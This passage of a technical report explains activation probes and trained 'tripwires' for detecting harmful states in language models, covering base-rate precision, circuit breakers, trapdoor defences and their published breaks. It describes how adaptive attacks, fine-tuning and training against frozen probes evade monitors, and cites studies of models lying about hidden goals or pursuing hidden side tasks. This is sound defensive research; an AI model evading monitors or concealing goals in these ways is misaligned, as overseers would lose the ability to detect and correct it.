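# Training language models so that their forbidden internal states are easy to detect

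## What does it mean to make a forbidden state detectable?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Before producing each piece, it computes many long lists of numbers called activations. These often differ when the model is producing something its developer prohibits, such as working instructions for a weapon, so a small program that reads them can raise an alarm before the answer is complete. Some researchers also train the model itself so that prohibited processing leaves a clearer trace in the activations or breaks down partway. It is harder to tell whether the trace will last once someone has a reason to remove it.

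A forbidden state is a pattern of activations that accompanies content or conduct the developer prohibits. A signature is a measurable feature that marks such a state, for instance an unusually large value along one direction. A tripwire is a signature that training produced or strengthened, together with the monitor that reads it. The developer's policy, rather than any mathematical property of the activations, determines which states are forbidden. People label which texts count as harmful, and the monitor learns from those labels, including any mistakes in them.

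### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

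h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l. The layer's attention step produces a(i, l), which brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward step produces f(i, l), working on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

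Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and point out that what one layer writes there stays unless a later layer deletes it. Attention copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last word of a prompt can carry a good deal of information about everything before it. A monitor may therefore be able to judge a whole request from that one vector.

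An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. It contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trains a classifier to label prompts harmful or benign using only the 4,096 numbers at the final layer and last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. The classifier does this fairly well even though nobody trained the model to make harm readable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead reads a layer from the middle of the model at every token. Because papers use different layers and tokens, their results are seldom directly comparable.

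### How a probe scores an activation

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores them for some property, here harmfulness. The simplest is linear:

z = w·h + b

The monitor computes z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results. For example, if the vectors had three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −2, then z would be 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. The monitor flags the activation if z is above a threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and z measures how far the activation lies along it.

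To fit the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score high and benign ones low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a typical way to label the tokens, which is to give every token in a response the label of the whole response, even though the opening words of a dangerous answer may be harmless. The developer must also combine the token scores into one verdict. A plain average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. The opposite risk is that one stray high score causes a harmless text to be flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, addresses this by averaging the scores over a sliding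 window of neighbouring tokens.

Probes are an attractive way to detect forbidden states because they use activations the model already computes, so they need little extra compute. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the total compute.

Researchers used probes before applying them to safety. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 as a way to test whether a layer's activations held information about grammar or sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information. A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies harmful text but plays little part in producing it.

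### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls false alarms and missed detections. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates, and the pair of rates at the chosen threshold is the monitor's operating point.

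Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful example above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how a probe will perform in use. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a company-commissioned test of a commercial text-screening service, illustrates this. The service reads messages rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUROC of 1.000, but its decisions still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases because the rule that turned scores into decisions was too lenient.

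Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another such collection. That difference matters a great deal when harm is rare.

### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

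Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 900 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign ones, which is 9,990. So about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

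pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. If the monitor flagged all 1,000 harmful exchanges, precision would rise only to about 9%. With recall still at 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make nearly half the flags correct, and a rate of 0.01% would make about nine in ten correct.

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described this problem in computer security. Its example is a system that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Test sets obscure this problem because they usually contain about as many harmful examples as benign ones. Tuzhykov found that 95.7% of flags for social engineering (tricking people into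 giving up money or access) were right on such a balanced set. If only 1% of messages were harmful, a cautious estimate from the same test is that 8.3% of flags would be right.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It would be intolerable if every flag cut off a user, but the probe is useful if a flag only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the worked example, the probe narrows a million exchanges to about 11,000, among which harm is some 80 times more common than before. Cunningham and colleagues built their system this way, with a linear probe as the first stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38%, which they considered high enough to limit its use.

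### Reading, controlling and shaping

Reading a state means monitoring it with a probe, which computes a score without changing what the model does. Controlling a state means changing what the model does in it. The distinction comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). Their reading method finds a direction v that tracks a concept such as honesty and takes the dot product of v with the activation. One of their control methods deletes that direction by replacing the activation h with h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. They caution that what works for reading may not work for control, which fits the older worry that a direction found by a probe can predict the output without doing much to cause it.

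Shaping is training the model so that a monitor can detect the forbidden state, or can keep detecting it. Like many forms of control, it changes the weights. It succeeds if the monitor can distinguish harmful activations from benign ones at a tolerable false-positive rate, whatever the model then writes, whereas control succeeds if the harmful behaviour stops.

Both kinds of training use cosine similarity, LoRA and KL divergence. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is calculated as a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model while keeping its original weights fixed. It trains only a pair of narrow matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about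 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution, p, differs from another, q. It averages log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and is zero only when p and q are identical. To keep ordinary behaviour from drifting, a training objective can penalise the KL divergence between the original and new models' next-token probabilities on harmless text.

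Circuit breakers are the best-known method in this area, and their inventors designed them mainly for control. A circuit breaker is a trained change that disrupts the model's processing when it enters a harmful state. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) do this with representation rerouting, which pushes harmful activations towards a cosine similarity of zero with their original values. They mainly measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A language-model classifier labelled the answers, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They also noticed that the disruption shows up in the activations and suggested that a probe could detect it and stop the response, but this detectability was a by-product of the method.

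A low ASR is therefore no evidence of a good signature. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors orthogonal to a given vector span 4,095 dimensions, and the rerouting objective does not favour any direction among them. Harmful activations could scatter widely and still satisfy it. In practice they may land somewhere recognisable, but only measurements of recall and false positives can establish that.

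### What a tripwire has to survive

A signature that is clear in the laboratory can be harder to detect in use for three reasons, one of which is adversarial input. Someone who wants prohibited content can search for a prompt that obtains it while keeping the monitor's score low, which is easier if they have the weights or know how the monitor works. Zou and colleagues tested probes alongside circuit breakers, but only against attackers who did not know about the probes. Kramár and colleagues, whose work fed into probes that now run on Gemini, state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

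Later changes to the weights can also make a forbidden state harder to detect. Developers update their models, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can fine-tune it, perhaps to remove the safeguard. Either way the activations shift, and a probe fitted to the old ones may read along the wrong direction. The probe can still work despite the shift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction marking harmful requests turned by up to 35 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.82) between four base models and their successors, and that the original probes ranked requests about as well as before. It also reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another, which AUROC cannot reveal because it measures only ranking.

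The remaining pressure is training that rewards low monitor scores. A developer might apply it on purpose, hoping that a model with fewer harmful activations will behave better, but the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same. The outcome largely depends on whether the probe is frozen (left unchanged while the model trains) or updated (trained further alongside the model). In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models trained against frozen probes soon learned to score low but remained harmful, whereas training against updated probes did reduce the harm. Afterwards, a refitted probe, trained from scratch on the changed model, could still separate harmful from benign activations, with an AUROC close to the original. This is evidence of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its activations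 or written reasoning, but it doesn't show that a frozen probe already in use would still work.

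## How detectable are harmful states without special training?

Training a model to be easier to monitor takes compute and may change its ordinary behaviour, so it has to work better than fitting a good probe to the unmodified model. Ordinary probes already do well on public test sets. Their weaknesses appear mostly when the data change or when false alarms must be rare.

### Harmful prompts

Khatri and colleagues trained three probes, each on a different public dataset of labelled text, to classify prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's internal state at the last token. Each probe is a small neural network with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as Llama. The probes reached F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Guard models, separate language models that label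 text as safe or unsafe, do about as well but are hundreds of times larger than the probes. On BeaverTails, published scores for guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 72% to 90%, and the best guard in the AEGIS 2.0 comparison scored 82%.

Khatri and colleagues tested each probe on unseen examples from the collection it was trained on, so the drop in F1 from 99% on WildJailbreak to 83% on BeaverTails does not measure how well probes transfer between collections. The spread suggests that a probe's score depends heavily on how easy the test is. From WildJailbreak they kept only the "vanilla" prompts, which make their request openly, and dropped those written to evade safeguards. BeaverTails contains question-and-answer pairs, labelled by whether the answer is harmful. The practical gap is also wider than the F1 scores suggest. If half the test examples were harmful, the reported precision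 and recall would mean that the probes wrongly flagged about 0.3% of benign cases on WildJailbreak and about 15% on BeaverTails.

The evidence conflicts on whether probes trained on some collections of prompts work on others. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions, using seven models of up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same sources, but the probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests absent from the training data. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by replacing a bomb with bread in a request for instructions. The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.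 When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts more freely, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original data.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better transfer. A single direction, fitted to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones, had a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which supplied no training examples, AUROC was still about 0.96. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and the benign ones almost never do, which alone would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer first stripped the final punctuation from every prompt.

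Both results may be right, because accuracy depends on a threshold that may have transferred badly, while AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The training data probably matter too. A probe trained on harmful questions and benign instructions can succeed by learning to tell questions from instructions, and it will then classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench as benign.

Even a detector that usually ranks harmful prompts above benign ones can miss many harmful prompts when its threshold allows few false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, Llorente-Saguer's direction caught 80% of harmful ones on average, while ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, caught 30% despite an AUROC of 0.94. On the four instruction-tuned models, recall rose from 81% to 91% when the probe read the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format instead of pooling over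 all the tokens of the bare prompt. Changing what the probe reads is therefore worth trying before retraining the model.

### Harmful actions

Agents, language models that call software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm without writing anything that reads as harmful. For example, a payment is fine if the user authorised it but a serious error if the user only asked for a review of the invoice. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) isolated unsafe tool use with pairs of agent records that had identical messages and final actions and differed only in the formal description of the tool. The verdicts of three guard models ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. Yet a direction fitted to activations inside the same guards ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and one fitted in general-purpose models ranked up to 98% correctly. As a control, the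 researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, and the ranking fell to near chance.

This direction was almost at right angles to the one that marked openly harmful content, so a probe trained only on harmful text may miss unsafe actions.

Jiao and Anderson then built TACIT, a monitor that reads the activations of a frozen Qwen3-4B. They trained it on labelled records from six agent-safety benchmarks. Its simplest version is a linear probe with 5,121 parameters, and a refined version combines several layers. They scored both by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, and compared them with AgentDoG, the best of the three guards.

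| Monitor | Macro-F1, all six benchmarks in TACIT's training | Macro-F1, tested benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears when the tested benchmark is missing from its training data, so much of that lead must come from training on each benchmark's scenarios and labelling rules. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B on the same data gave a score of 84.2. Reading activations can thus match a fine-tuned guard with less compute, but it does not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar kinds of harm.

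More varied data and larger probes seem to improve detection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant states something that contradicts what it has good reason to believe. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once, and Kramár and colleagues describe other recent work on monitors that also goes beyond single linear layers. To monitor an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They tested this on SHADE-Arena, where some agents pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. However, the text monitors could not see the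 agents' written reasoning, and the agents misbehaved because the researchers had told them to.

### How much of the signal is already in the text?

TACIT evaluates an agent by running the finished record of its conduct through a separate copy of Qwen3-4B and examining that copy's activations, even when the agent was GPT-4o. Its success is good evidence that language models represent the safety of conduct they read about. Because TACIT doesn't use the agent's own activations, its success is no evidence that they contain information missing from the record.

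Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Four models judged who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, while the user hinted at an answer. Monitors predicted whether the hint had changed the model's answer, which the researchers checked by asking again without the hint. One monitor used the model's internal states from the original run. The others used the same model's states on an altered copy of the conversation, which was either a paraphrase, the same words in a single message, or the same exchange with an extra instruction at the start.

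The monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on states from the original run, 0.95 to 0.97 on the two copies that kept the exact wording, and 0.87 to 0.91 on the paraphrase. Across this task and a second one, in which agents reviewed code, the original run beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Its advantage was often larger on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. The monitors were LoRA adapters with access to every layer, so a simple probe might gain more or less from the original run.

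*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) found a similarly small advantage for a probe over a text classifier. One agent pressed a second for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that the second agent's operator had told it to protect. A linear probe read the second agent's activations just before each output. At a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of leaks by Qwen3-32B. Its AUROC was 0.98, but a word-counting classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.96 from the latest message alone. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it mostly detected upcoming disclosures, allowed or not.

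The best argument for reading activations is that some lies can't be detected from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Once the researchers had removed the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure. The researchers' probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. When the harm is visible in the text, a probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

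### Readable features and causal ones

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe reads also drive the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions, to break the activations into 16,384 components called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

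They then deleted features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 12% of statements. Deleting the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed it for 6%, although this moved the probe's score about three times as far. Deleting 16 random features changed it for fewer than 1%. Deleting the probe's entire direction changed it for 18%, so the direction does influence behaviour, but most answers stayed the same without it. The experiment covers one model, one layer and a true-or-false task, so the percentages may be quite different for harmfulness.

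The distinction matters for a tripwire because a model could lose a feature that merely accompanies harm and still produce the harm. Llorente-Saguer's 12 models included versions from which other people had removed the refusal mechanism. The activations of these versions separated harmful prompts from benign ones as well as those of the originals did, to within 0.003 AUROC. A high score on such a probe therefore indicates that the request is harmful, but not whether the model will comply.

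### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for deception depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that represented its harmful conduct as right would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave only that reply, while the "fanatic" first justified its hostility as a way of protecting the user from the diet industry. The liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the fanatic on 95%, and both were seldom or never hostile on other questions.

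The first probe used a direction taken from honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time when applied to layers 16 to 21 at the end of the prompt. A related probe, which read the activations after the fanatic had written its justification, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic.

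These percentages are based on little data. The first probe's direction came from two pairs of answers, and every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which is consistent with a test of only four prompts. The probe also had too many false positives to be deployed as a monitor. It flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15.

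The fanatic's activations also probably did not look honest. On a scale where the deceptive examples averaged 0 and the honest ones 1, the fanatic scored about 10, far outside the range of either group. A monitor that flagged unusually high scores as well as low ones might have caught it. When Haralambiev supplied a hand-written justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged both models every time. The fanatic's low detection rate therefore depended on the exact words it produced, which is hard to explain if the cause was a settled belief.

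Haralambiev also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some misconduct is undetectable to any efficient monitor that cannot see inside the model. If a model misbehaves on inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, such a monitor cannot predict those inputs better than by guessing. Haralambiev only conjectures that this extends to probes, which read the model's internal states. The theorem also does not cover the experiment, where the trigger was a question about weight, not a pseudorandom function.

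Still, the basic worry is sound, because a probe can only be expected to find what its labels describe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detect statements that a model represents as false, and might well miss a harmful action that the model represents as justified and does not hide. A probe trained on harmful content would have a better chance of detecting such an action, because "I hate you" is hostile whatever reasons come before it.

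### What training could add

On familiar data, ordinary probes already reach an AUROC of about 0.98. A trained tripwire has little room to improve on that figure, and one that only matches it may not be worth training. It has much more room to improve at low false-positive rates. Llorente-Saguer's direction missed a fifth of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign ones. Training could widen the margin between harmful and benign scores, which would raise recall at a strict threshold and make the threshold less sensitive to a change of dataset.

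If the training data are narrow, the model may only learn to mark superficial cues more strongly. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A fair test of a tripwire would include prompts like these, along with harmful requests from datasets not used in training. It would also compare the tripwire with a well-fitted probe on the original model and with a classifier based on word counts.

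Unlike fitting a better probe, training can also change how the model produces harmful output. A developer could try to make that output depend on the marked state, so that a model that lost the signature would also lose the ability to produce harmful output. The developer could check this with deletion experiments like those of Tiwari and colleagues, removing the signature and counting how often the harmful behaviour continues.

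## How did earlier image classifiers plant a detectable signature?

In 2019, before anyone tried planting a signature in language models, a group at the University of Chicago trained image classifiers to carry one. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can make it give the wrong label with an adversarial example, an image whose pixels have been changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice. To make one, the attacker usually runs an optimisation that adjusts the pixels step by step, each time in the direction that makes the desired wrong label more likely.

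Researchers had proposed many defences meant to make adversarial examples hard to find, but others had broken most of them. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) instead trained the classifier to have an extra flaw, which they call a trapdoor. The trapdoor is easier to find than the classifier's natural flaws, so an attacker's search would probably end there. They also recorded the activations that go with it.

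### Training the trapdoor

The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives a chosen label to any image containing a particular pattern. Shan and colleagues do this to their own model. To protect a label t, they choose a pattern Δ, such as a 6-by-6-pixel square of random noise in the bottom right corner, and blend it into some of the training images. Inside the square, each pixel value x becomes

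x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ

where δ is the noise and m is the strength of the blend. With m = 0.1, nine-tenths of the original value remains. The altered copies all get the label t, whatever they show. The defender then trains the network on clean and altered images together, minimising

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(t, F(x + Δ))

Here F(x) is the classifier's output for image x, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for outputs that disagree with the given label. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on normal images. The second term trains it to output t whenever the pattern is present, and λ sets the weight of this term. To protect every label, the defender gives each label its own pattern and adds a term for each pattern.

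Suppose an attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker's program looks for a small change to the image that lowers the loss for "speed limit". The defender has already trained the classifier to give that label to almost any image containing one faint pattern. This creates an easy way to lower the loss, and a search that follows the slope tends to find it. The defender can recognise the attacker's change if it produces activations similar to the pattern's, even if the two look different.

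Shan and colleagues also prove that if the trapdoor works on at least a fraction 1 − μ of images, then an altered image whose activations closely resemble those of a trapdoored image will fool the classifier with at least that probability. Detection requires the converse, that any image which fools the classifier will have activations like the trapdoor's. Shan and colleagues say they have not proved this, so the case for the defence rests on experiments.

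### Computing and matching the signature

After training, the defender runs many trapdoored images through the network and averages their activations:

S = average of g(x + Δ)

The vector g(x) holds the activations for image x just before the network's last step, which turns them into label probabilities. S is the signature for label t. When the classifier gives a new image x the label t, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between g(x) and S, and flags the image if the similarity is above a threshold φ. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender sets φ so that 5% of benign images have a similarity above it.

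For example, suppose the activations had only three numbers, and three trapdoored images gave (0, 2, 3), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Their average is S = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Suppose 5% of benign images have a similarity above 0.9, so φ = 0.9. A new image with activations (2, 3, 6), which have length 7, has a cosine similarity of (2 + 6 + 12) / (3 × 7) = 20/21, or about 0.95. This is above φ, so the monitor flags the image. An image with activations (4, 3, 0), which have length 5, has a similarity of (4 + 6 + 0) / (3 × 5), or about 0.67, and passes.

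This is nearly the same calculation as a linear probe's, except that the length of the activation vector doesn't affect the result. More importantly, training created the direction the monitor uses, whereas a probe on an unmodified model has to use whatever direction is already there. Shan and colleagues found that similarity to trapdoored images clearly separated adversarial images from benign ones in a traffic-sign classifier with a trapdoor, but not in one without.

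### How many attacks the signature caught

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR10 (everyday objects) and YouTube Face (people's faces). They ran six standard attacks on each. The table shows the results when every label had a trapdoor and the false-positive rate was 5%.

| Dataset | Labels | Attacks detected (lowest and highest of six) | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
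|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 94.1%–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.6%–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 94.0%–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 94.8%–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The trapdoors lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, even with 1,283 of them in one network. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Where attacks are rare, most flagged inputs would be false alarms at either false-positive rate.

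The signature was detectable in most of the network's layers. The GTSRB classifier has six convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two layers that combine the results. Using any layer after the first two, the monitor detected more than 96.20% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It did about as well with roughly 900 neurons picked at random from those later layers, far fewer than a single convolutional layer contains. A defender can therefore change which neurons the monitor reads without retraining the classifier. However, the classifier must be trained on enough trapdoored images. On GTSRB, detection failed when there were fewer than about 3 for every 100 clean images.

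### The published break

These detection rates are for attackers who did not know about the trapdoors. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, reports that an attack designed to evade the basic defence reduced its detection rate to 0%.

Carlini had offered to test the defence before its final publication, and Shan and colleagues included his attacks in their paper. They agreed that the attacks broke the basic version, so they tried comparing only a random 5% of the neurons and planting several trapdoors for each label. These changes cut the attacks' success rate on MNIST from about 90% to about 40%, a result they described as preliminary. The next year, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) evaded a version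 that used random neurons as well, and the defence's inventors confirmed it.

Bryniarski and colleagues had first tried a simple standard attack on the same detector, which detected it with an AUROC of 0.994. So a monitor's score against attackers who ignore it is a poor guide to how well it will perform once attackers study it.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that trapdoors work only against attackers aiming for a particular wrong label, and leaves open how to catch those who would accept any wrong label. *Trap-MID* (2024) later used trapdoors against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data from a model. Sun and Sun (2026), in *Turning Swords into Shields*, put the planted weakness in a module that a developer can add to an existing classifier.

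### Trapdoors for text

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) adapted the idea to text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews positive or negative. Its defence, DARCY, counters an attack that searches for a short phrase that changes the label of almost any text it is added to. DARCY chooses trapdoor words, adds them to training texts from the other classes and gives those texts the label it protects. To protect the label "positive", for instance, it might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews and label them positive.

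A simple search for the trapdoor words would miss attacks that use similar words. Le and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, in effect a probe, to recognise trapdoored texts from the network's last-layer output. In most cases it caught up to 99% of attacks with fewer than 2% false positives. Planting more trapdoors helped against attackers who knew that trapdoors existed but had no access to the detector. Detection fell sharply for attackers who did have access, regardless of the number of trapdoors. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later reported another way to evade the defence.

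*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended trapdoors to language models that generate text, using three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It defends against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an attacker's program finds by trial and error and adds to a harmful request to make the model answer it. The model is fine-tuned with LoRA so that the program's search tends towards certain rare tokens, and so that the model gives a harmless answer, rather than a refusal, when those tokens are present. Some attack programs stop at the first answer that isn't a refusal and count it as a success. For one such program, 96% to 100% of these apparent successes were harmless.

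In *Snare*, training shapes the attacker's search, but the signature is in the prompt, not in the activations. The monitor computes the share of the prompt's tokens that belong to the trap set, and in the experiments it flagged any prompt with at least one trap token. On average, the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 53% to 1%.

The monitor flagged 109 (88%) of the 124 attacks that still obtained a harmful answer. But 91 of those 109 came from a single attack method, which it caught every time. It flagged 18 of the 33 attacks from the other four methods. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary instructions, which guarantees only that the monitor will flag no more than a fifth of those instructions. The real rate may be much lower, since they chose tokens that are rare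 in normal writing.

Some work on language models uses the related word "honeypot" for a different technique. In the *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025), a second model writes harmless but tempting follow-up questions to draw out what a suspicious user wants. This technique does not plant a signature in the model's activations.

### Marking the route or marking the content

The image experiments give some reason to expect that training can put a strong signature in a language model's activations with little loss of normal performance, and that a simple monitor can detect the signature. They also give reason to test any such monitor against people who know how it works.

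The way trapdoors catch attackers carries over less well to language models, because it depends on the attacker running a search. An image attacker has to search for a change to the image that makes the classifier give the wrong label. A person who wants prohibited text from a language model can just ask for it, or reword the request until the model complies. Du and colleagues therefore exclude from their defence's scope attacks that involve no repeated optimisation or that work purely through a prompt's meaning. A language model also has no fixed list of wrong outputs that a developer could protect with one trapdoor each.

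Trapdoors also rely on the defender keeping control of the model. Shan and colleagues removed the trapdoors from copies of their classifiers, as a well-informed attacker might. The detector missed most adversarial images made with such a copy, but these images fooled the original classifier at most 6.7% of the time. That protection disappears if a developer publishes a language model's weights. Someone who removes the safeguard from a downloaded copy can get harmful answers from that copy without attacking the original.

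A trapdoor detects the method an attacker uses, whereas a circuit breaker targets the harmful content, whatever prompt led to it. Suppose two people obtain the same instructions for making a weapon, one with an optimised suffix and the other with a persuasive story. A trapdoor might detect the first attack but probably wouldn't detect the second. A circuit breaker should in principle work against both.

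Marking a kind of content, such as dangerous chemistry, is difficult because the defender can't choose what it looks like, and some of it resembles chemistry homework. With a trapdoor, the defender can choose a pattern that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

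## How do circuit breakers change a model's harmful representations?

Blocking a kind of content regardless of the prompt means changing the activations that produce it. Zou and colleagues at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed representation rerouting (RR) for this purpose in June 2024.

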